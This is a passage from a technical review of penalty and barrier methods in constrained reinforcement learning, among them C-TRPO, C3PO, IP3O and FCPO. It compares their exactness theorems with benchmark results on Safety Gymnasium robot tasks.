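APPO did less well when Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *PPO-EAL* on four robot control tasks with limits on how often the robot may exceed a speed, position or torque threshold. It met the limits on two tasks. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it ended with violations 3.4% of the time against a limit of 1%, worse than PPO with no constraint. It also broke the speed and torque limits for a walking robot. Ding and colleagues had to extend some baselines to handle several constraints, so unsuitable settings may explain part of the failure.

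Ding and colleagues' own method, PPO-EAL, changes the multiplier only once per batch of data. An optional extra term also raises the multiplier when the cost is rising and lowers it when the cost is falling. In the walking task, the method stayed within its limits with quadratic coefficients up to 20 times the default, but broke some of them at larger values. They attribute these violations to amplified noise, among other causes. Without the extra term, the policy exceeded the torque limit on several of five random seeds.

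PPO-EAL's exactness theorem is wrong as stated. The method adds a quadratic term that starts at the limit to an ordinary Lagrangian, so the penalty's slope is λ_k + L max(0, g). According to the theorem, for every multiplier close enough to λ*, any feasible point with zero gradient is a first-order solution of the constrained problem. But in the quadratic example with λ_k = 2.1, the gradient is zero at x = 0.9, which is feasible but not a solution, because the limit doesn't bind there and the objective is still falling. The proof treats this penalty as equivalent to the shifted one, which starts λ_k/L below the limit.

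The difference between the two penalties matters whenever the multiplier is too large. At λ_k = 2.1, the shifted penalty with L = 10 leaves a margin of only 0.009, because its slope weakens as soon as the cost falls below the limit, while the unshifted penalty leaves 0.1 for any L. Belouadah and colleagues also start their quadratic term at the limit. They claim only that the term preserves the first-order solutions of the constrained problem. This is correct because the term's value and slope are zero at every feasible point. The term speeds up recovery from a violation but doesn't correct excessive caution.

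Some tasks limit the cost in every state rather than on average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the augmented Lagrangian method to these tasks. It uses a neural network that learns a multiplier for each state and adapts the penalty factor during training.

### C-TRPO and the receding barrier

The methods described so far add a penalty to the objective and then correct its slope. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) leaves the objective unchanged and puts the barrier into the rule that limits the size of each update.

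They build on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. At each update, TRPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ. Constrained TRPO, or C-TRPO, adds a second term to the divergence. Let b be the current policy's distance below the limit and a the estimated increase in cost. With a logarithmic barrier, the added term is β times

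D_B = −log(1 − a/b) − a/b.

This barrier divergence is zero at a = 0 and infinite at a = b, where the new policy would reach the limit. Its slope at a = 0 is also zero, so D_B does not push an unchanged policy away from the limit, whereas IPO's fixed barrier does so at every point. The objective therefore contains no penalty whose slope would have to match λ*.

D_B depends only on the ratio a/b, so each update can cover at most a fixed share of the remaining distance to the limit. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, that share is about 13%. A policy that starts one unit below the limit and always moves the maximum share is 0.23 units below it after 10 updates and 0.0007 units below it after 50.

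The barrier's curvature at the current policy is 1/b², which still grows without bound near the limit. This would make fixed gradient steps unstable if the barrier were in a loss function, but in C-TRPO it shortens steps toward the limit and barely affects steps parallel to it.

The policy follows a path close to the central path, the curve traced by the optimum of a log-barrier objective as t increases from zero to infinity. In the linear example, if training starts at x = 0 with infinitely small steps and the Kullback–Leibler term is ignored, the distance to the limit after training time τ is 1/(1 + 2τ). The optimum of a fixed log barrier with t = τ is 1/(2τ) below the limit. At τ = 10, these distances are 0.048 and 0.050. Longer training therefore has much the same effect as increasing t, so the barrier weakens without separate adjustment.

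Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in this limit of small steps and exact gradients, a policy that starts safe stays safe and its return converges to the best return the constraint allows. The proofs cover finite CMDPs and assume that the parameters can represent every policy, an assumption that practical neural networks satisfy only approximately.

In practice, C-TRPO has to estimate b, and an error can push the policy over the limit, where D_B is undefined. C-TRPO then ignores the reward and only lowers the cost. In the experiments, it returned to normal training once the cost fell to 80% of the limit (20 for a limit of 25). This recovery phase in effect tightens the limit temporarily. If noise triggers it repeatedly, the average cost stays below the actual limit, even though the theory predicts no offset.

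In tests on eight tasks, C-TRPO earned about as much reward as the leading methods and violated the constraints notably less over all of training than the other high-reward methods. Its performance depended closely on accurate cost estimates. Raising β above 1 lowered the return, partly because the estimate of the barrier divergence is noisy. As β approaches zero, the method approaches CPO, which has no barrier and tends to exceed the cost limit.

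### C3PO's moving hinge

C-TRPO inherits TRPO's expensive updates and needs a separate recovery mode. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic and colleagues replace the barrier with a hinge that fits into PPO's loss. The method, C3PO, minimizes

L_PPO + κ max(0, A_C − min(b, wb)).

Here L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, A_C is the clipped estimate of the increase in cost, and b is again the current distance below the limit. The rate w is between 0 and 1. When the policy is safe, b is positive and the update may raise the cost by wb without penalty. When the policy is unsafe, b is negative, so min(b, wb) equals b and the loss is the same as P3O's. The user therefore needs neither a safe starting policy nor a recovery mode. Setting w = 1 gives P3O's loss everywhere.

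The rate w controls how fast the policy approaches the limit but doesn't affect where it ends up. The experiments used w = 0.05, so an update that uses its full allowance leaves 95% of the distance to the limit, and cutting that distance tenfold takes about 45 such updates. For updates that raise the cost, a given w allows the same policies as bounding C-TRPO's barrier divergence by −log(1 − w) − w, which is 0.0013 for w = 0.05.

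For a single update, the exactness theorem shows that penalizing the excess over the allowed cost increase gives the same solutions as forbidding it, provided κ exceeds that update's multiplier. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as the proof for the ordinary hinge. Because the update holds the state distribution and the advantages fixed, it is a convex problem in the policy, though not in the network's parameters. The main text also allows κ to equal the multiplier, but the appendix proof requires κ to be strictly larger, as does P3O's proof.

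The theorem's multiplier differs from λ*. In the quadratic example, an update from x = 0 with w = 0.05 may go no further than x = 0.05, where the objective falls at a rate of 2.95. A coefficient of 2.5 is therefore too small to enforce this limit, even though it exceeds λ* = 2, and without PPO's own restraints the policy would jump to x = 0.5. Later updates still lead to x = 1 in this example, but the paper does not prove that the whole sequence of updates converges to the constrained optimum.

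C3PO is exact because it keeps a kink, at the edge of the allowed increase. Gradient steps can oscillate across that edge, as they do with P3O, but while the policy is far below the limit, the edge is too, so an overshoot does not violate the constraint. The hinge's earlier overshoot of about 0.2 would become a violation only when the policy was within roughly that distance of the limit. C3PO then has the same difficulty as a fixed hinge, including the noise in the estimate of b. A run that ends before this stage avoids the difficulty but leaves a margin, which may help explain why C3PO's mean cost ended below the limit on six of eight benchmark tasks.

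### An extra variable

Huyer and Neumaier found a way to let the optimizer choose the smoothing width itself. For a single constraint, the simplest version of their penalty adds a variable y ≥ 0 and minimizes

f(x) + max(0, g(x))²/y + ρy

over x and y together, where ρ is the penalty coefficient. At y = 0, the function equals f(x) if x satisfies the constraint and is infinite otherwise.

For a fixed y, this is a quadratic penalty with an offset of λy/2. At that offset, the derivative of the objective with respect to y is ρ − λ²/4. If ρ > λ²/4, reducing y always lowers the objective, so the optimum is at y = 0, where the violation is zero. The method avoids the slope condition in the same way annealing does, but without a schedule.

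*Smooth Exact Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) explains why adding a variable y helps. An exact penalty on g itself needs a kink at the limit. With the added variable, the only exact penalty is the term ρy, which enforces y = 0. Because y cannot be negative, this linear term is enough and no kink is needed.

Dolgopolik (2018), in *Smooth exact penalty functions II*, then proves that the new penalty is exact if and only if the ordinary nonsmooth penalty is. The proof minimizes over y first. For a point that violates the constraint, the best choice is y = max(0, g)/√ρ, and substituting it gives

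f(x) + 2√ρ max(0, g(x)).

This is the hinge penalty with κ = 2√ρ. If the hinge is exact for κ above κ*, the new penalty is exact for ρ above κ*²/4. In the quadratic example, ρ must exceed 1. If the multiplier were 20, ρ would have to exceed 100, whereas a hinge would need only κ > 20. Dolgopolik shows that multiplying the squared term by ρ as well reduces the threshold for ρ to κ*/2. With several constraints, the equivalent nonsmooth penalty is the square root of the sum of squared violations. It is exact whenever the sum of hinges is, though possibly at a larger coefficient.

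Some versions also cap the violation by making the penalty infinite once the violation reaches a set size. If the objective falls faster far outside the limit, the cap can help by ruling out distant minima that would otherwise require a large ρ. In one of Dolgopolik's examples, steepening the distant part of the objective raises the threshold for ρ without bound, but with a cap the threshold stays at ¼. However, the search has to start with a small enough violation.

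Some of the kink remains. The penalty is smooth while y is positive, but its curvature in g is 2/y and the solution is at y = 0, so the curvature keeps increasing as a gradient method converges. Stopping at y = 0.002 limits the curvature to 1,000, which is already high, and leaves a violation of about 0.002 in the quadratic example.

Noise would also cause problems for an agent that estimates its cost. Suppose the policy is exactly on the limit and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Half the batches then appear to violate the constraint, so the average squared violation is ½ instead of zero. With ρ = 4, the best y is 0.35, so the smoothing never disappears. After minimizing over y, the penalty's average slope at the limit is 56% of the equivalent hinge's slope. As with a softplus, the optimum is then on the limit only if λ* happens to match that slope.

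Dolgopolik cites applications that include optimal control, where the system's equations are usually known and the optimizer can compute the constraint exactly. The penalty does not seem to be common in policy training, and none of the policy optimization methods described above uses it.

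## Do training experiments show the predicted offsets?

Training experiments only partly show the predicted offsets. Methods that learn a multiplier usually finish close to the cost limit, as the theory predicts, but methods with a fixed penalty often don't. Training runs with exact hinge penalties have finished with costs anywhere from far below the limit to more than ten times it. In one large comparison, runs with a log barrier finished above the limit on eight of nine tasks, even though the barrier's exact optimum is always safe. Most of the predicted offsets are small compared with the errors from noisy cost estimates and incomplete training.

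### Hinge penalties in the C3PO benchmark

Milosevic and colleagues compared eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with five seeds per method and a cost limit of 25. In the four locomotion tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Hopper), a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for moving too fast. In the other four, the robot has to navigate without entering unsafe areas.

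The table gives the results for P3O and C3PO, the two methods that keep a hinge. It also gives a rough multiplier for each task, calculated from the benchmark's results as unconstrained PPO's extra reward divided by its extra cost, both relative to the highest-reward method within the limit. If both policies earned the highest possible reward at their costs, λ* would be about this large or larger, because the highest possible return is concave in the limit.

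| Task | Rough λ | P3O cost | P3O reward | C3PO cost | C3PO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.6 | 21.2 ± 2.5 | 3122 | 15.0 ± 4.7 | 3043 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.7 | 27.0 ± 1.1 | 3020 | 13.3 ± 6.4 | 2458 |
| Humanoid | 0.34 | 4.2 ± 2.2 | 5492 | 1.2 ± 0.9 | 5389 |
| Hopper | 0.32 | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 1633 | 9.9 ± 1.7 | 1674 |
| CarButton | 0.05 | 40.9 ± 18.2 | 0.2 | 53.4 ± 22.3 | 2.3 |
| PointGoal | 0.27 | 17.1 ± 6.2 | 5.7 | 37.9 ± 1.7 | 23.8 |
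| RacecarCircle | 0.06 | 13.1 ± 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.0 ± 1.7 | 25.9 |
| PointPush | none visible | 14.1 ± 9.4 | 0.7 | 20.2 ± 10.0 | 4.5 |

P3O's recommended coefficient is 20 and C3PO's was 30, both several times larger than any multiplier in the table. Both methods should therefore finish at the safety cost limit of 25 wherever it binds, but P3O came within 10% of the limit only on HalfCheetah. On PointPush the limit may not bind, since unconstrained PPO earned less reward than C3PO and had twice the safety cost.

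C3PO's violations on CarButton and PointGoal are the clearest conflict with its exactness theorem. On PointGoal, the spread is too narrow for a few bad seeds to explain the result. Above the limit, C3PO's loss is the same as P3O's apart from the coefficient, yet the two methods finished 21 units apart, on opposite sides of the limit. This gap probably comes from how training proceeded, since a difference in their optima can't explain it. The paper mentions a linear schedule for κ as well as the value 30, so the penalty may have been weak while the policy was learning to reach goals.

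P3O has the opposite problem on PointGoal, where it earned a reward of 5.7 at a cost of 17.1, while C-TRPO earned 19.3 at a cost of 23.3. Suppose a robot chose at random, at the start of each episode, between C-TRPO's policy and standing still, which earns no reward and should incur almost no cost. With the odds set so that its average cost matched P3O's, it would earn about 14. P3O's low cost is therefore a sign of poor learning as much as of caution.

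### Barriers, softplus penalties and learned multipliers

Belouadah and colleagues tested twelve methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with five seeds, 10 million steps and a limit of 25. Their own method, CSPO, adds the following penalty to the negative reward:

λ_k g + (α/2) w max(0, g)², with w = 1/‖∇g‖².

The slope of this penalty is λ_k + αw max(0, g). Because the multiplier λ_k keeps changing until g = 0 or λ_k = 0, the rule φ′(u) = λ(u) predicts no offset at a binding limit. The rule predicts a margin for IPO's log barrier. It also predicts a margin for EPO's softplus if the penalty is strong, but a violation if it is weak. PPO-Lagrangian should finish on the limit if its multiplier settles.

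The table gives final costs with 95% confidence intervals. The costs are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Task | IPO | EPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 13.9 ± 1.1 | 24.3 ± 1.7 | 24.5 ± 0.3 |
| Humanoid | 30.4 ± 4.2 | 13.1 ± 0.5 | 25.5 ± 0.7 | 18.0 ± 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.8 ± 0.8 | 10.9 ± 2.9 | 24.6 ± 3.6 | 15.5 ± 4.1 |
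| Hopper | 27.1 ± 2.8 | 12.1 ± 5.1 | 22.6 ± 7.1 | 7.1 ± 6.1 |
| Swimmer | 25.6 ± 1.4 | 19.2 ± 0.9 | 30.5 ± 4.6 | 4.8 ± 5.1 |
| CarButton | 34.7 ± 1.0 | 24.2 ± 1.3 | 25.8 ± 2.2 | 23.4 ± 0.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 ± 0.6 | 25.2 ± 0.5 | 26.8 ± 2.0 | 24.0 ± 0.4 |
| PointButton | 28.6 ± 0.9 | 24.3 ± 3.8 | 24.1 ± 4.7 | 24.4 ± 0.3 |
| PointGoal | 27.5 ± 0.5 | 24.6 ± 1.4 | 22.0 ± 1.6 | 23.7 ± 0.4 |

IPO should keep costs below the limit, but its costs exceed the limit on every task except HalfCheetah. The paper lists a penalty factor of 10 for IPO. If this factor is t, which divides the logarithm, the margin on PointGoal should be about 0.4, using the rough multiplier of 0.27. If the factor multiplies the logarithm instead, the margin should be 37, which is more than the limit itself. Neither margin explains the cost of 27.5, since both would put the cost below the limit.

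Noise is a likely explanation. Each batch in these experiments has 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of PointGoal. If the standard deviation of cost between episodes is about 26, which is plausible for this task, the standard error of the batch average is about 5.8. With a true margin of 0.4, almost half the batches would then appear to violate the limit, and the logarithm would be undefined for them. The final cost depends mostly on how the program handles those batches. If it falls back on a penalty with a slope below λ, the cost will rise above the limit.

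EPO finished below the limit on eight tasks, as expected with a strong softplus penalty, but the size of its margin doesn't vary consistently with the multiplier. Humanoid and PointGoal have similar rough multipliers, yet EPO's margin was 11.9 on Humanoid and 0.4 on PointGoal. Normalization could explain much of this difference. EPO normalizes the constraint value, so one unit of smoothing can correspond to far more cost on a task where costs vary widely, and unconstrained PPO's cost was 783 on Humanoid and 51 on PointGoal.

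The learned multipliers fit the theory best. The final cost of APPO, the augmented Lagrangian method, was within two units of the limit on Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah, Hopper, CarGoal, PointButton and PointGoal, but was 2.6 on Swimmer. CSPO finished within two units of the limit on five tasks and well below it on the other four. On Hopper, CSPO had the highest reward of all the methods at a cost of 7.1, so the methods that finished nearer the limit there had not found the constrained optimum.

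Even a multiplier that works perfectly could leave the reported cost slightly below 25, because it controls the mean, while the reported cost is an interquartile mean. For example, the results 22, 23, 24 and 31 have a mean of 25 but an interquartile mean of 23.5.

Comparing CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian nearly isolates the effect of one smooth term, the squared hinge. Setting α = 0 turns CSPO into PPO-Lagrangian, and both used the same initial multiplier and multiplier learning rate. Adding the squared hinge shortened the average violation on all nine tasks, for example from 7.1 to 3.1 training epochs on PointGoal and from 14.0 to 5.2 on Ant. This is good evidence that a smooth penalty can speed up recovery when a multiplier corrects the offset. But Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for locomotion and navigation, and the comparison doesn't test replacing a hinge with a smooth penalty.

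### IP3O and its smoothing width

Hazra and colleagues' method, Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O), smooths its penalty only below the limit. If the penalty's slope above the limit, η, exceeds the multiplier, λ, the margin below the limit is α log(η/λ), where α is the smoothing width. When η is ten times λ, the margin is 0.2 for α = 0.1, 1.2 for α = 0.5 and 2.3 for α = 1.

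The IP3O experiments used α = 0.5 for speed-limited robots, 0.1 for the Goal and Button navigation tasks, and 1 for tasks in which robots circle near boundaries or collect objects, with a limit of 25 throughout. The training curves show that IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the speed-limit tasks and the circling and collecting tasks. On Goal and Button, where α was smallest, its policies often exceeded the limit but earned more reward.

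A direct test of α on HalfCheetah and Humanoid showed the same trend. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward and led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 did little to improve safety. The effect of lowering α fits the predicted direction, because a narrower width leaves a narrower margin. The violations don't fit unless η was below the multiplier, because otherwise the exact optimum would still be safe. Ordinary fluctuations in cost could explain them, since a margin of only 0.2 would let the cost cross the limit about half the time.

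Hazra and colleagues also report that IPO failed to find a safe policy on the navigation tasks. This agrees with Belouadah and colleagues' results but is not fully independent evidence, because both groups took their IPO code from the OmniSafe library.

### Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the hinge in a form that is easier to optimize. Its method, FCPO, introduces a slack variable ξ, requires g + ξ = 0 and adds a penalty of σ max(0, −ξ). Since ξ = −g, this is the ordinary hinge σ max(0, g), so the rule predicts that the cost will end at the limit whenever σ exceeds λ.

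FCPO updates the policy, the slack and a multiplier in turn, a procedure called the alternating direction method of multipliers. Solving the slack update by hand gives a new multiplier of

λ_k + ρg, limited to the range 0 to σ,

where ρ is the weight of a quadratic term. This is the augmented Lagrangian update with a cap. The slack update smooths the hinge into a Moreau envelope, and the multiplier shifts that envelope until its optimum is on the limit. σ only sets the cap, so raising it should make no difference once it exceeds λ*.

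Sun and colleagues tested this by varying σ from 5 to 40. The table's last column gives the cost in a separate evaluation in which the policy always took its most probable action instead of sampling one.

| Task | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 | σ = 40 | Without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 20.6 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| CarCircle | 23.9 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 30.9 | 33.5 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 29.8 |
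| CarGoal | 29.5 | 29.3 | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.4 |
| Ant | 23.0 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 24.8 | 24.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 23.8 | 24.0 | 24.1 | 25.8 | 5.9 |

On six tasks, the final cost was between 20.6 and 25.8 for every σ. This is the best published support for exactness, although the Ant results list the same reward and cost for σ = 5 and σ = 40, which may be a copying error. On the two Goal tasks, the cost exceeded the limit for every σ. Increasing σ eightfold on CarGoal changed the cost by less than one unit, so the violation there is unlikely to come from a coefficient below the multiplier.

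The comparison with P3O is weaker evidence. It uses one training seed and ten evaluation seeds, and P3O's results for CarCircle exactly match CPO's. P3O's cost on Humanoid was 286, compared with 4.2 in Milosevic and colleagues' benchmark. On PointGoal, P3O earned a reward of 0.8 at a cost of 27.9, while FCPO earned 21.3 at 29.8. Both methods use an exact hinge, so the difference probably comes from how they optimize it.

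### Legged robots

The predicted pattern appears most clearly in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), a study of walking robots that compared IPO with P3O. The policy trained with IPO clearly satisfied its constraints and performed better, while P3O's policy finished near the limits and sometimes exceeded them. The paper attributes the difference to the gradient that IPO's barrier has inside the safe region and P3O's hinge lacks. The same mechanism produces the margin in the slope condition.

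*ECO* (2026), a study of energy use in humanoid walking, found little difference between IPO and P3O. A Lagrangian method worked best of the four constrained methods tested. The paper reports that both penalty methods needed a carefully tuned coefficient for each constraint, and that P3O needed separate ones because the constraints had different units and sizes. In theory, one large κ should be enough for all the hinges, and a pure barrier doesn't depend on the units of cost at all. The need for tuning suggests that these methods were not reaching their exact optima.

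*SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a common complaint that small penalties leave policies unsafe, while large ones make them too cautious and recovery is difficult. A hinge penalty avoids this trade-off once κ exceeds λ* if the constraint cost is known exactly, but not if the cost is estimated from noisy batches. With noisy estimates, training settles where a fraction λ/κ of batches appear to violate the limit, so raising κ pushes the policy further inside the limit.

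All these comparisons use robots or simulated vehicles. Milosevic and colleagues suggest fine-tuning language models as a future use for C3PO.

### The offsets beside other errors

Noise alone could move P3O's cost in PointGoal by about half the limit. With κ = 20 and λ = 0.27, P3O should settle where only 1.3% of batches appear unsafe. If the batch error is 5.8, as estimated above, that point is about 13 units below the limit. P3O's actual cost of 17.1 ± 6.2 is consistent with this, although its low reward suggests other problems too. The same calculation fails on CarButton, where it predicts a cost below the limit but P3O exceeded it.

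The table compares predicted offsets with other differences in cost. The first three rows assume that the penalty and the theory use the same units for reward and cost.

| Source | Example | Size in units of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus offset | Width 0.1, κ = 20λ | 0.3 |
| Log barrier margin | t = 10, λ = 0.27 | 0.4 |
| IP3O margin | α = 0.5, η = 10λ | 1.2 |
| Variation between seeds | P3O in the C3PO benchmark | 1 to 18 |
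| Same method in two papers | P3O on Hopper, 14.6 and 24.4 | 10 |
| Noise under a hinge | P3O on PointGoal, estimated | 13 |
| Sampled or preferred actions | FCPO on HalfCheetah | 19 |

In these examples, smoothing moves the cost by about one unit or less, and the other sources usually move it by more. This result depends on the assumed units, however. P3O multiplies its constraint value by 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A program that applied a softplus of width 0.1 to that scaled value would in effect use a width of 10, and the offset would be 29 instead of 0.3. The hinge has no width, so the same scaling wouldn't move its optimum.

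Errors in the surrogate, the estimate of how an update will change the cost, are harder to measure. Sun and colleagues' bound allows one update to exceed the limit by up to √(2ε)γδ/(1 − γ)², where ε limits the size of the update and δ is the largest average cost advantage in any state. With ε = 0.02, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the maximum is about 20 units. Real errors are probably much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case.

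A mismatch in time horizons can add to this error. With γ = 0.99, the surrogate in CSPO multiplies the average cost advantage by 100, but an episode of PointGoal lasts 1,000 steps. An update that adds 0.01 to the cost of every step therefore adds 10 to the episode's cost but only about 1 to the surrogate's estimate. The policy can exceed the limit before the change is measured in the next batch.

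The critic, a network that predicts future costs, is another source of error. Belouadah and colleagues warn that estimates of the cost gradient may be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. None of the results above separates critic error from surrogate error, so their relative sizes are unknown.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate smoothing

The methods differ in much more than the shape of the penalty. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, the penalty factor is 20 for P3O, 10 for IPO and 0.2 for APPO, and the number has a different meaning in each method. EPO adds two networks and an adaptive weight to its softplus. C3PO moves its hinge during training and may also change the coefficient. If two methods finish at different costs, any of these differences could be the cause.

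A method's name doesn't guarantee a particular penalty. *Arm-Constrained Curriculum Learning for Loco-Manipulation of the Wheel-Legged Robot* (2024) says it uses P3O, but its printed objective has a log barrier instead of the hinge. *CaT* (2024), a study of a four-legged robot, grouped similar constraints and turned limits on foot contacts and step timing into rewards when reproducing P3O, because P3O struggled to converge otherwise. The resulting baseline has a different constrained optimum from the original task.

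Researchers also measure final cost differently. Milosevic and colleagues use the final policy, Belouadah and colleagues average over the last 100 epochs, and Sun and colleagues use deterministic actions in their main comparison. The theory describes the average cost of the policy as trained, including its random actions. FCPO on HalfCheetah appears to meet the cost limit almost exactly with sampled actions, but to leave a margin of 20 with deterministic ones.

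The most serious gap is that papers rarely report the multiplier λ. Without it, a cost below the limit could result from a strong softplus, a weak barrier, a noisy hinge or a limit that doesn't bind. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give each state its own multiplier and call the largest one intractable to estimate. They fix the penalty factor κ at 5 and expect some unsafe actions despite the exact penalty, because κ may be too small and because sampling and approximation introduce errors. Their method therefore corrects each action with up to 20 small gradient steps before the agent takes it. The multiplier is easier to obtain for a single limit on average cost, because a Lagrangian baseline learns an estimate during training.
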